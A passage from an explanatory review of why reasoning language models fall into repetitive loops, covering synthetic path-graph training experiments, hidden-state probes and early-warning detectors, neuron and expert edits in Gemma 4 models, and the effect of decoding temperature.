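Loop rates show which models loop, but explaining why requires knowing what probabilities the training traces should have taught the model at each step. Nobody knows these probabilities for a real model, so Pipis and colleagues trained small models on an artificial task where they are known. They found two ways in which imperfect learning can cause loops. A model may take an easy repetitive step because the right next step is hard to learn. It may also have several equally good options and keep choosing one that has already failed. The paper's corrected version, from October 2026, changed many of the numbers. The results below are the corrected ones, except where an earlier figure is given for comparison.

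### A hard step against an easy one

Suppose at a certain kind of point in an argument, a teacher model takes the next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. A student that learned these probabilities exactly would always take the next step under greedy decoding. But the right next step depends on the problem, while almost any student can learn to restate a fact. If the student can't tell which of several steps is right, it has to divide the 70% among them, which can leave restating as the most likely single option.

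Proposition 3.1 in the paper formalizes this for $n$ equally common kinds of context. In contexts of kind $i$, the training data contain the hard action $a_i$ with probability $1-p$ and the easy action $a_0$ with probability $p$. The learner can't tell the kinds apart, so it must use the same probabilities in all of them. The best fit to the training data gives probability $p$ to the easy action and $(1-p)/n$ to each hard one.

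For the proof, let $q_0$ be the learner's probability for the easy action and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ its probabilities for the hard ones. Training minimises the average loss, which is high when the learner gives a low probability to what the data contain:

$$L = -p \log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_i$$

The probabilities must add up to 1. The loss is convex, so it has a single minimum, where moving a tiny amount of probability from one action to another no longer helps. This requires

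$$\frac{p}{q_0} = \frac{1-p}{n\,q_i} = \mu \quad \text{for every } i$$

with the same constant $\mu$ throughout. Hence $q_0 = p/\mu$ and $q_i = (1-p)/(n\mu)$. These add up to $1/\mu$, so $\mu = 1$, which gives the result. The learner simply matches how often each action occurs across all the contexts that look the same to it.

With $p = 0.3$, the probabilities are as follows.

| Hard actions the learner can't tell apart | Probability of each hard action | Probability of the easy action | Greedy choice |
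|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | hard |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | hard |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.30 | easy |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.30 | easy |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.30 | easy |

Greedy decoding switches to the easy action once $n$ exceeds $(1-p)/p$, which is 2.33 here, so three indistinguishable steps are enough. The student still assigns a total probability of 0.7 to moving on, and with sampling at temperature 1 it would do so 70% of the time, though usually with the wrong step. Greedy decoding chooses to restate because restating is more probable than any single step. If the restatement leads back to a similar point, the model restates again.

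Pipis and colleagues call this "risk aversion", although the argument doesn't require the model to weigh risks. They also suggest it is one reason many instruction-tuned models loop less, since those models' training examples contain fewer restatements. If $p$ were 0.01, a model would have to be unable to tell 100 possible steps apart before greedy decoding produced a restatement.

### A graph with one hard choice

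The artificial task builds on a puzzle from *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024). The model reads a list of connections that form a star-shaped graph, in which several branches lead from a root and each ends in a leaf. It must write the path from the root to a given leaf. An easy method is to trace the path back from that leaf and reverse it.

Models trained to predict the next token nevertheless fail. During training, the model always sees the correct path so far, so it can find each later node by looking up the previous one in the list. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, predicting the later nodes no longer trains it to trace back from the goal, which it would need to do to choose the right branch at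 the first step. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), accuracy on this step stayed at chance on new graphs, even as the model memorised the training examples.

Pipis and colleagues turned the path into a walk that sometimes starts over:

1. They generate a graph with five branches, each four connections long, and add a separate start node that leads only to the root. The nodes have random labels.
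2. The model reads the list of connections, the start and the goal.
3. The training example continues with a walk. At each node before the goal, including the start, the walk moves one node closer to the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.
4. A model with 85 million parameters learns from 2 million such examples, then writes walks on graphs it has never seen.

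If S is the start, R the root and D the goal, a walk might be S, R, S, R, A, B, S, R, A, B, C, D. Each jump back to S represents restating or starting over.

Jumping back is easy to learn because the model only has to copy the start label. Moving forward is also easy except at the root, where the model must choose among five branches. The proposition predicts that the model will give each branch probability 0.14 and the jump back 0.30. Greedy decoding should therefore jump back from the root to the start, where moving forward has probability 0.7, and keep alternating between the two.

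The trained model did this at low temperatures. At temperature 0.2, its walks returned from the root to the start 6.16 times on average. The proposition's probabilities imply about nine returns for each branch taken, because temperature 0.2 raises each probability to the fifth power before rescaling, which increases the probability of jumping back from 0.30 to about 0.90. At temperature 1, they imply fewer than one return. The model returned somewhat less often than predicted, perhaps because it can use the history of the walk. In greedy runs, its probability of jumping back tended to fall over successive visits to the root.

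A higher temperature reduced the looping but didn't help the model find the goal. Accuracy was below the chance level of 20% under greedy decoding and close to 20% at higher temperatures. The training walks never enter a wrong branch, so the model had no examples of recovering from one.

In a second version, the training walks sometimes explore. At the root, they take the correct branch with probability 0.5, a wrong one with 0.2 and the jump back with 0.3. They return to the start after reaching a wrong leaf. With this training, accuracy was close to zero under greedy decoding and rose with temperature, because the model could now try another branch after a failure. At temperature 1, though, its walks were 2.74 times as long as those of a learner that reproduces the training probabilities exactly.

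Most of this extra length comes from the difficulty of choosing the correct branch at the root. A perfect learner takes that branch with probability 0.5, while a student that can't tell the branches apart takes it with probability 0.14. Under the rules of the walk, that student's walks would be about 3.6 times as long as the perfect learner's. The trained model's walks were shorter than that, possibly because it became less likely to take a branch that had already led to the wrong leaf. Temperature gets the model out of the loop between the start and the root, but it doesn't help the model learn which branch to take.

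#### Easier graphs and smaller models

When the graph's branches were only two connections long, the same 85-million-parameter model found the goal almost every time. Shorter branches leave less to trace back, so the first step is easier to learn. This matches the AIME results, where most models looped less on easier problems.

Severe looping returned on this easier graph when Pipis and colleagues used models with 14.2 million and 7.1 million parameters. A step can therefore be hard to learn because the model is too small, or because training fails to find a solution that a large enough model could represent, and in both cases the model jumps back.

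The smaller models also looped for another reason. The proposition assumes that the easy action keeps its training-data probability of 0.3. In greedy walks, the smaller models gave it average probabilities of 0.472 and 0.745 at the root, compared with 0.286 for the large model. Walks that loop visit the root more often, so they count for more in these averages. When every walk is weighted equally, the smaller models' averages fall to 0.356 and 0.532, still above 0.3. The paper's hypothesis is that this happens because jumping back is both common in the data and simple to learn.

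### Choosing the same wrong branch again

A model can also loop when there is nothing hard to learn. In another experiment on the graph with longer branches, each training walk takes one of the five branches uniformly at random, follows it to its leaf, and returns to the root only after reaching a wrong leaf. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2 at every visit to the root, so with sampling it would eventually reach the goal.

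The trained model came close to these probabilities, with small errors. The same branch was the most probable on consecutive visits in 80.46% of cases, compared with the 20% expected if the visits were unrelated. Pipis and colleagues call these "temporally correlated errors". If the errors were random at each visit, the most probable branch would keep changing, and greedy decoding would try one branch after another.

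The errors were small. The branch that a greedy walk visited most often had an average probability of about 0.21 instead of 0.20. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely branch, however small its lead, so the model went down the same wrong branch repeatedly and reached the goal in only 44.43% of walks. It would have succeeded in about 20% if it had always stuck to its first choice. Sampling works much better here than when the first step is hard, because the probabilities are already nearly right. At high temperatures, the walks were about as long as those in the training data.

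A small change to the training walks removed the greedy loops. The first choice is still random, but once the walk has tried a branch, that branch's probability drops by 0.1 on all later visits and the untried branches share the difference. After one failure, the failed branch has a probability of 0.1 and each of the other four has 0.225. That gap is more than ten times the model's typical error, so the error no longer decides the choice. With this training, greedy decoding reached the goal every time and never tried the same branch twice.

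The paper also tests a case that combines both problems. The graph has ten branches, and the training walks take the correct one with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. Under greedy decoding, a perfect learner would go straight to the goal. The trained model reached it in only 15.0% of greedy walks and visited one branch an average of 16.89 times. At temperature 1, accuracy rose to 79.8%.

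The suggested explanation is that failing on a branch makes the model more likely to choose it again. At first, the model can't tell the ten branches apart. After trying one and failing, it can recognise that branch as a wrong one the walk has visited, and such a branch has a probability of 0.125 in the training data. The model still can't distinguish the other nine, so it divides the remaining 0.875 equally among them, about 0.097 each. The branch that just failed is now the most probable. The model therefore loops even though it has learned as well as it can, given what it can distinguish.

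### How a loop strengthens itself

Both mechanisms explain how a loop can start, and self-reinforcement then helps keep it going. In two AIME traces from OpenThinker3-1.5B, Pipis and colleagues found that the probability of the most likely next token rises towards 1 after the final loop begins. They call this effect a "catalyst" because it makes an existing loop harder to leave.

To see where it might come from, they returned to the task with the hard first step and replaced 0.1% of the training examples with walks that only alternate between the start and the root. The model behaved almost as before early in a walk, but once it had looped for a while, its probability of jumping back rose towards 1 in most walks. Without the added examples, that probability stayed about the same or fell. At temperature 0.2, in the version without exploration, the added examples raised the average number of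 returns from 6.16 to 33.52 and lowered accuracy from 19.83% to 9.95%.

A thousandth of the data can have such a large effect because a long loop is strong evidence that the model is continuing a looping example. An ordinary walk moves from the start to the root and straight back with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while a looping example always does. Each round therefore multiplies the odds that this is a looping example by 1/0.21, or about 4.8. The odds begin at roughly 1 to 1,000, so the probability that the walk is a looping example is about 70% after five rounds and above 99% after eight. A perfect learner in such a loop would also predict that it continues, but under greedy decoding it would never have entered the loop.

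The catalyst has an effect only when a loop already exists. In the experiment with five equally good branches, the effect became clear when 1% of the examples contained loops. At that level, the average probability of the most visited branch rose from 0.209 at the first visit to the root to 0.797 at the tenth. The effect was slight with sampling, because random choices usually broke the repetition before it could build up. A model trained with the 0.1 reduction had no greedy loops, and adding looping examples didn't create any.

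Some evidence suggests that the same cause operates in ordinary text. *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation* (2023) compares language models trained on different versions of a dataset. The model trained on the original text fell into loops under greedy decoding. The one trained on a version without repetition sometimes reused a sentence but didn't loop.

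The weaker effect that Xu and colleagues found for improbable sentences doesn't always appear. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), enough copies raised the probability of even random-token sentences from near zero to close to 1.

Training data can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on the same text can differ in how often they repeat. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) started each of 17 released models from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly added the most probable next token, giving the model only the last two tokens as input. Pythia-160M ended up repeating one token forever in 43% of runs, compared with 5% for GPT-Neo-125M, a model of similar size trained on the same collection of text. Larger models in the two families differed in the same way.

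In both families, most of the models tended to reach the same token, a line break. The Pythia models then kept repeating it, while the GPT-Neo models went on to produce other tokens. Something other than the text and the model's size must explain this difference, and Vera Zúñiga doesn't claim to know what it is. The test is also very different from a reasoning trace. A companion paper found that adding only nine tokens of earlier text could completely change a model's result.

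### Two real traces

Pipis and colleagues compare their mechanisms with two traces from OpenThinker3-1.5B on AIME 2025. In Problem I-7, about twelve letters paired into six words, the model eventually repeats that each word is a sorted pair. In Problem I-5, about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, it repeatedly reaches the same contradiction.

The team cut each trace at a critical point and had both the student and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from there. Each model wrote five greedy continuations, plus 50 sampled ones at each of two temperatures. GPT-5 then judged whether each sampled continuation made progress. The table shows how many of the 50 did.

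| Where the trace was cut | Temperature | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-7, just before the final loop | 0.7 | 1 | 34 |
| I-7, just before the final loop | 1.0 | 8 | 32 |
| I-5, at the first contradiction | 0.7 | 19 | 50 |
| I-5, at the first contradiction | 1.0 | 21 | 48 |
| I-5, in the final loop | 0.7 | 10 | 34 |
| I-5, in the final loop | 1.0 | 27 | 42 |

Problem I-7 fits the hard-step mechanism well. To make progress, a model had to state at least one useful insight, such as that no pair can consist of two letters from H to L. The student rarely did so, but it could always repeat the rule about alphabetical order. All five of its greedy continuations looped. The teacher's greedy continuations took two distinct forms, and neither looped. One reached the correct answer, and the other missed a case.

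The repeated contradiction in Problem I-5 looks more like the behaviour of the model that keeps taking the same wrong branch. In all five greedy continuations from the first contradiction, the teacher found the mistake immediately and went on to the right answer. The student repeated the faulty argument two or three more times before noticing the mistake, and later got stuck elsewhere. The match isn't exact, because the model's probabilities were nearly correct when the branches were equally good, whereas here the student escaped in 19 of 50 samples and the teacher in all 50. Pipis and colleagues therefore consider the trace closer to the ten-branch experiment, where the training data clearly favour the right choice but the student can't identify it.

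Wolf and colleagues' theory may explain why noticing the contradiction wasn't enough. In their ideal search, each time a model identifies a step as wrong, it multiplies that step's relative probability by a fixed factor below 1. This works quickly if the model can find the earliest mistake. But if it only identifies mistakes in the second half of an $n$-step attempt, and every wrong path can continue in at least two ways, the chance of a correct first step doesn't improve during the first $2^{n/2}$ attempts (about a thousand for a 20-step argument). In the I-5 trace, the student notices the contradiction at the end of the argument but not the earlier mistake that led to it.

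The final loop in the same trace complicates the account. The student is looking for three different digits from 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 that add up to 17. It has found all three possibilities (8 + 6 + 3, 8 + 5 + 4 and 7 + 6 + 4) and only needs to count them and move on, but it keeps listing them. When the teacher continued from this point under greedy decoding, it got stuck in the same loop all five times.

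The teacher had no trouble at the earlier cut, so the text it was given probably matters. The later text contains several rounds of the failed argument and many copies of the same lines, so self-reinforcement would be strong there. The teacher may also have learning errors of its own. Either way, a much better model can get stuck in a loop that a student started, and the student's lower probability of making progress is only part of the reason the loop continues.

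### What the padding correction changed

The correction concerns padding, the filler tokens added to make sequences the same length. It affected the experiments on graphs, but not the loop rates in released models or the tests on the two AIME traces, which don't depend on those experiments. The table compares the main results before and after the correction.

| Result | Earlier version | Corrected version |
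|---|---|---|
| Hard first step: length at temperature 1, relative to a perfect learner | about 4 times | 2.74 times |
| Equal branches: same branch most probable on consecutive visits | 96.7% | 80.46% |
| Equal branches: greedy accuracy | near chance (20%) | 44.43% |
| Equal branches, probability of tried ones reduced by 0.1: same branch most probable on consecutive visits | 61.6% | no branch revisited |
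| Equal branches: looping examples used to show the catalyst | 0.1% | 1% |

There is still evidence for both mechanisms, but the evidence for correlated errors is weaker than it first appeared. The earlier version cited the 61.6% as evidence that the bias was robust, because the model still favoured branches it had tried when the training data discouraged this. That argument no longer holds for a reduction of 0.1. The earlier version also reported that the 85-million-parameter model overestimated the probability of jumping back, whereas the corrected version reports this for smaller models and for the early stages of training.

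### From the graph to a real model

Every step in the graph is a single token, but a step in a real trace may take fifty. Pipis and colleagues argue that the proposition still applies, because the probability of a step is the product of its tokens' probabilities and training raises both together. But greedy decoding compares individual tokens, not whole steps. Suppose five possible next steps have a probability of 0.14 each and a restatement has 0.30. If all five steps begin with "So" and the restatement begins with "Wait", then "So" has a probability of 0.70 and the model moves on. If the five steps begin with different words, greedy decoding picks "Wait" and the model restates. Whether the model loops can therefore depend on wording, which the graph doesn't represent.

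The AIME tests show that the student gives less probability to useful steps than the teacher does, but not that it spreads the rest over many plausible alternatives, which the proposition also requires. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is hard to sort a real model's possible continuations into separate actions and measure the probability of each. The two traces come from one small model, so they can't show how many loops either mechanism causes. Some loops don't fit the hard-step account, such as those of the Phi-4 reasoning models after they have presented an answer.

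All the models in the graph experiments learned by imitation, so the experiments don't test reinforcement learning. The paper argues that reinforcement learning could have the same effect, because it roughly amounts to training a model on the best of its own attempts, and the model may learn those imperfectly too.

The task has no equivalent of abstention either. The goal is always reachable and the ordinary training walks always end there, so the model is never trained on an example of giving up. By the logic of the proposition, abstention would be another easy action, since a model can write that it can't solve a problem without knowing the right next step. If abstentions were more common than restatements at such points in the training data, greedy decoding would produce an abstention. That would fit CaRL's success in training Qwen3-8B on failed traces that ended in an abstention. Ending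 some of the training walks with an abstention would be a simple test of this idea.

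## What happens inside the model during a loop

When a model's weights are public, researchers can record the numbers it computes as it generates text. The model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers called the token's hidden state. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head spreads a total weight of 1 over those tokens, and these attention weights show how much it draws from each one. The layer also has a small network (an MLP) that processes one token at a time and whose units are called neurons.

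The final hidden state determines the next-token probabilities, and their entropy measures how uncertain the choice is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.90, while 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005 have an entropy of 0.06.

Recordings of a model's hidden states can't show by themselves why it loops. Repeated text gives the model nearly the same input in every cycle, so its hidden states will look alike whatever started the loop. To test whether a component contributes, researchers have to change it and see whether the loop stops. They also need to try random changes of the same size, because almost any change can make the model generate different text.

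### Before and after the wording repeats

Duan and colleagues recorded loops in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. When the text starts to repeat, entropy drops towards zero, whereas in normal runs it keeps fluctuating. They also compared the hidden states of the same token, such as a "But" that opens a paragraph, across cycles. After several cycles, the states were almost identical from one cycle to the next, with a cosine similarity close to 1. These measurements describe loops well, but they don't explain why loops happen.

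The team averaged the hidden states within each sentence and sorted the sentences of a trace into 200 clusters, which turns each trace into a path from cluster to cluster. In the loops they plotted, the path began to circle through the same few clusters while the sentences were still worded differently. They plotted only a handful of traces from each model, and a cluster can group sentences by style as well as by meaning. One cluster contains both "Wait, let me think differently" and a sentence about having misread the problem. In another, Qwen3-8B writes that there seems to be no solution even though the problem says there is one. The model may have been right that there was no solution, because some LoopBench puzzles are impossible.

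Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping and 50 normal samples and found that words such as "But", "Wait" and "Maybe" also peak in number just before a statement loop, as does the attention they receive. They conclude that attention to these words drives the loop. But when a trace contains more of these words, they tend to receive more attention in total, and the team did not test the effect of removing them or blocking attention to them. The surge could equally be a sign that the model is stuck. Numerical loops start differently, usually when a calculation calls for a long run of repeating digits that fills the recent text.

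A loop probably persists because of how the model distributes its attention. Attention weights are highest for the first few tokens and the most recent ones, forming a V when plotted against position. This pattern also appears in normal writing, where it does no harm. In a loop, however, the most recent tokens are all copies, so the model draws mostly on repeated text and becomes more confident about repeating it again.

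Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, tested this kind of explanation by intervening on the intermediate results that a model stores for earlier tokens so that later tokens can attend to them. When LoopGuard detects persistent repetition in the output, it deletes the repeated span from this store. This reduced the share of looping runs by more than 90 percentage points on long-document prompts designed to cause loops. (The prompts come from a benchmark also called LoopBench, which is unrelated to the one by Duan and colleagues.) The result is good evidence that loops depend on the model's access to recent copies of the repeated text. But LoopGuard also thins out the rest of the store, so deleting the copies may not account for the whole effect, and the experiment doesn't show how loops start.

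### Whether models repeat themselves "self-knowingly"

*Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) claims in its subtitle that reasoning models waste tokens on useless repetition "self-knowingly". The evidence is a linear classifier that uses the hidden state at each paragraph break to predict whether the paragraph belongs to a stretch of repetition. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and compares it with a threshold.

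To train the classifier, the team collected 1,000 traces from each model and marked paragraphs that were almost identical in meaning to an earlier one (an embedding similarity of at least 0.99). They labelled everything from the first run of several such paragraphs onward as repetition. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the classifier was 90–94% accurate on four benchmarks under greedy decoding. At temperature 0.6 it was 78–94% accurate, with the lowest figure on AIME 2025. One trace keeps repeating the question of why adding 6,270 and 3,737 in steps gives 9,997, although the sum is 10,007. The classifier's score rises from almost 0 at an early mention to 1.000 after many repetitions.

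A separate classifier trained on labelled examples can detect the repetition from the model's hidden state, so the hidden state contains information about it. This doesn't show that the model uses the information to decide whether to stop. The labels may also make the classifier's task easier, because all the positive examples come from later in a trace than the negative ones.

A second study, *Speculative Probing* (2026), suggests that the signal has little to do with self-knowledge. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote reasoning traces, and GPT-5.4 labelled them for loops that make no progress. Four smaller models then read the traces. A small classifier that used only a model's hidden state at the last token was right 84–90% of the time, on a test set where guessing would score 50%. These models were reading another model's text, so the information must be available to any capable reader.

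Xie and colleagues also say that models rarely escape once they start repeating. That holds for greedy decoding, where 82–98% of the 7B model's later paragraphs were near-copies. At temperature 0.6 the share was 14% on AIME 2025 and 22% on MATH500, so many of those runs must have moved on to something new.

The classifier is useful regardless of what its signal is called. When it flags two long paragraphs or five short ones in a row, the system cuts the text there and adds a sentence about focusing on the core problem. The model then has a few thousand tokens to finish. Under greedy decoding, this shortened the average response by 25–57% and lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At temperature 0.6, there was less repetition to cut, and responses became 1–27% shorter. Some runs started looping again after the cut.

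### Warning before a loop starts

A classifier that recognizes an established loop can save tokens, but an earlier alarm would leave more room to change course. Duan and colleagues score each sentence with a linear classifier and combine the scores by cumulative-sum detection (CUSUM). This method keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed their normal level and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. If $x_i$ is the score of sentence $i$ and $r$ is the normal level, the total is

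$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Suppose r is 0.2 and the alarm threshold is 1. Scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.0, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 give totals of 0, 0.7, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.7. The total crosses the threshold during the run of moderately high scores at the end, not after the single high score near the start. The actual detector also requires the total to stay above the threshold for three to five sentences.

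Across eight reasoning models, the detector flagged 64–76% of statement loops before the wording repeated, on average 37–51 sentences (about 1,300–1,900 tokens) ahead. It also raised false alarms in 24–34% of normal runs. That rate is oddly high, because the threshold was 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest total in 50 normal runs, and fewer than one in 50 similar runs should have crossed it. The normal runs in the test may have been longer or harder.

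If 5% of 1,000 runs loop, the detector would give 38 early warnings and 266 false alarms at the rates for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (76% of looping runs and 28% of normal runs). False alarms also inflate the early-warning figures, because a detector that goes off in 28% of normal runs will go off by chance in some runs that later loop, and those alarms count as early warnings.

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*. They set each detector's threshold in advance so that it raised an alarm on at most 5% of normal responses in a separate set, then compared the timing of its alarms with that of random alarms set to the same rate. The models were instruction-tuned, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and only a few percent of their responses looped.

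For Apertus-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, more than half of the first alarms on looping responses came before the loop, and the median alarm came 137–232 tokens ahead. For Mistral-7B, most came after the loop began. Simple rules based only on the text or the model's confidence gave early warnings barely more often than random alarms did. A standard measure of accuracy would not have shown these differences, because a rule that fires only when a response hits the token limit separates looping from normal responses almost perfectly but gives no early warning.

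Hidden states contain some advance warning of a loop, but the amount depends on the model. When false alarms have to be rare, 200 tokens of warning is probably more realistic than 1,500. These studies did not run the stricter test on reasoning models, whose gradual shift from restatement to copying might give more warning.

Duan and colleagues also tried interrupting loops by inserting an instruction such as "Conclude now and provide the answer." R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then finished its reasoning within about 4,000 tokens in 80% of 50 statement loops, or 88% when they inserted the instruction at the early alarm, a difference of four runs. They did not measure whether its answers were right, or test whether an irrelevant sentence would have the same effect.

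### Editing neurons in Gemma 4

Lazaridis and colleagues went further and permanently changed parts of four Gemma 4 models that loop when they write long factual lists. They first captured a loop and set the output of each layer's attention or MLP to zero, one at a time, to see how much the probability of the loop's next token changed. In the most promising layers they then ranked the neurons. If neuron $n$ has activation $a_n(p)$ at position $p$, and $t$ is the loop's next token, its score is

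$$\Delta_n = -\sum_p a_n(p)\,\frac{\partial \log P(t)}{\partial a_n(p)}$$

The score estimates how the token's log probability would change if the neuron contributed nothing. A score of −0.2 means that removing the neuron would make the token about 18% less likely, so the neuron supports the loop. The team tried removing such neurons or reversing the sign of their contribution, and amplifying neurons with positive scores. Each layer of the 26B model routes each token through a few of its 128 small networks, called experts. In that model, the team switched off experts instead.

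They chose the edits by generating full responses, then tested the same edits with new random seeds on six new prompts. Four of these were rewordings of prompts known to cause loops, and two asked for the US states and the chemical elements. The table shows the number of loops in 96 responses per model. The last column is the average for five random edits of the same kind and size, calculated from the published rates.

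| Model | Edit | Before | After | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1 neuron reversed, 1 amplified | 6 | 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | 3 neurons removed | 18 | 2 | 14.6 |
| 26B | 3 experts switched off | 9 | 6 | 5.6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons removed | 13 | 3 | 8.6 |
| All four | | 46 of 384 | 12 of 384 | 33.4 |

The selected edits removed 34 loops and the random ones about 13. Random edits probably helped because the researchers had picked prompts on which the unedited models loop, so any change was likely to reduce looping. The choice of neurons clearly mattered for E4B, and for 31B when it wrote a reasoning trace first, but not for 26B. All the loops occurred on the four reworded prompts, and once the analysis accounts for having so few prompts, the reduction for each model separately could be zero.

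The 26B result shows why correlation isn't enough to establish cause. The model used the three selected experts for under 6% of tokens before a captured loop and for over 60% inside it, yet switching them off worked no better than switching off three others.

In the paper, reversing a single neuron in E2B eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 responses used to choose the edit. On new prompts and seeds, loops only fell from 6 to 4, because the edit prevented five but caused three new ones. A two-neuron edit worked better, but E2B finished 81 of its 96 responses instead of 90 and left more items off its lists.

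E2B also shows that the place where a loop is visible may not be the best place to stop it. In one loop over constellations, the model gave the start of "Scorpius" a probability of 0.99997. Removing the MLP output in layer 13 lowered this to 0.017, and removing it in layer 14 or 15 had a similar effect. But permanent edits to later layers, such as layer 15, made the model repeat a different constellation. The edit that worked was to a neuron in layer 10, even though removing that neuron changes the word's probability by less than 0.0001 at any one position. Lazaridis and colleagues think its small effect adds up over hundreds of tokens.

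The neuron rankings varied greatly between loops when the team recomputed them for six captured loops in E4B and six in 31B. Even for loops on the same prompt, the average rank correlation was 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in 31B, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Each loop may depend on different neurons, or the score may be too noisy to find the shared ones.

Edits also reduced loops in Qwen3.5-4B from 74 to 42 in 400 responses, according to the team's own detector. Of the 111 runs that stopped repeating after the edits, according to Liquid AI's detector, 54 still reached the token limit before finishing.

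### Self-correction over facts the model can't recall

The first tests of Gemma 4 stopped at 1,536 tokens. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the edits still worked in the two small models, but 26B and 31B often failed in another way, producing long self-correction that repetition detectors tend to miss. For example, 31B repeatedly proposed and rejected "The Detail" as a title from *The Wire*. Lazaridis and colleagues call this "doom looping". It can settle into exact repetition or continue in new words until the token limit.

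The next table shows how runs ended on the three prompts most likely to cause this. Each row covers 48 runs with no repetition penalty. Loops here include lists that end up repeating one entry.

| Model | Loop | Endless self-correction | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, unedited | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31B, unedited | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

The edits cut the number of loops from 43 to 22, but the total number of runs that never finished rose from 66 to 77, so counting only repeated text would have made the edits look successful.

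The researchers suggest that the models lack the facts they need, and that suppressing repetition can't supply them. That fits the prompts, which ask for obscure titles, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A direct test would be to give the model the correct titles in the prompt and check whether the self-correction disappears. Self-correction also seems to share components with useful checking. When the team switched off the experts most active during long self-correction in 26B, the model began to loop on a list of Pokémon that it had handled well before. The 31B edit had a similar side effect. Before the edit, the model completed the list of 88 constellations in five of eight runs at the 4,000-token limit, after checking its coverage letter by letter. The edited model usually skipped the check and completed the list only once.

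### One mechanism or several

*Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) describes two ways of making models produce the same repeated text. In the first, a Pythia model continued a snippet of ordinary writing under greedy decoding and fell into a cycle by itself. In the second, the prompt was two copies of that cycle, which encourages copying.

Pythia-1.4B produced the same output after ordinary writing and with the copying prompt, but the internal recordings differed. After ordinary writing, the model was confident from the first cycle, and many attention heads each contributed a little. With the copying prompt, its confidence started low and rose quickly, and a few heads made most of the contribution. Two heads were active in both cases, but after ordinary writing they reached full strength only at the second cycle, when there were earlier copies to attend to. With top-p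 sampling and several copies in the prompt, the model kept repeating in both cases, but it stuck to the same text with the copying prompt and often changed to a new cycle after ordinary writing.

Mahaut and Franzon conclude that distinct mechanisms can produce the same repetition, but part of the contrast may come from the prompts. A bare fragment gives a model little to predict from, so the model would be expected to start with low confidence. The researchers also measured what the attention heads favoured without switching any off, and they used older base models with at most 6.9 billion parameters.

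The shared heads behave somewhat like induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) disabled the 3% of heads that behaved most like induction heads at the start of a repetition, which sharply reduced repeated output. Disabling random heads also reduced it somewhat, and disabling a larger share of induction heads brought the repetition back. Induction heads therefore contribute to repetition, but the model can evidently repeat itself without them. A survey, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), likewise attributes repetition to attention heads and neurons acting together, not to one faulty part.

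Loops probably have several causes but continue in the same way. Once the recent text consists of copies, attention to those copies makes another one likely, whether the model is repeating digits, constellations or "But wait". The best evidence for this is LoopGuard, which usually ends a loop by deleting the copies from the model's memory. The first few copies can come from a step the model can't find, a fact it can't recall or a calculation with repeating digits. In Gemma 4 31B, removing the neurons that ranked highly on both of two prompts about TV series, *The Wire* and *Firefly*, only reduced the number of loops from 13 to 9–11 in 64 runs. Combining the separate sets of neurons for the two prompts and removing them all left no loops.

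Endless self-correction fits the shared part of this account less well and may need a separate explanation, because its wording keeps changing and it became more common when edits suppressed exact copying. Researchers could test how much digit loops, statement loops and long self-corrections have in common by switching off the same attention heads during each of them in one reasoning model.

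## Decoding experiments: temperature, sampling cut-offs and repetition penalties

Decoding experiments change only the rule for picking tokens, not the model's raw scores, so they can help separate these two causes of a loop.

### Temperature

Pipis and colleagues ran their AIME test at six temperatures from 0 to 1. Every open reasoning model looped less as the temperature rose, and the loops had mostly disappeared by the upper end of the range. An invented example shows why the effect is so strong. Suppose a model is repeating a 50-token paragraph and, at temperature 1, each repeated token has a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative has 0.01. The model then has about a 40% chance of leaving the loop during each copy. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds in favor of repeating each token, from 99:1 to 9,801:1, which reduces the chance of leaving to about 0.5% per copy. At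 temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so it never leaves the loop.

The OpenThinker3 students still wrote longer traces than their teacher at the higher temperatures. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a "stopgap". Raising it breaks up loops, as it did in their graph task, but doesn't make the student better at finding the next step. The difference in length is only indirect evidence for this, because wrong answers tend to be longer and the students probably got more problems wrong. Comparing traces on problems that both models solved would be a fairer test.

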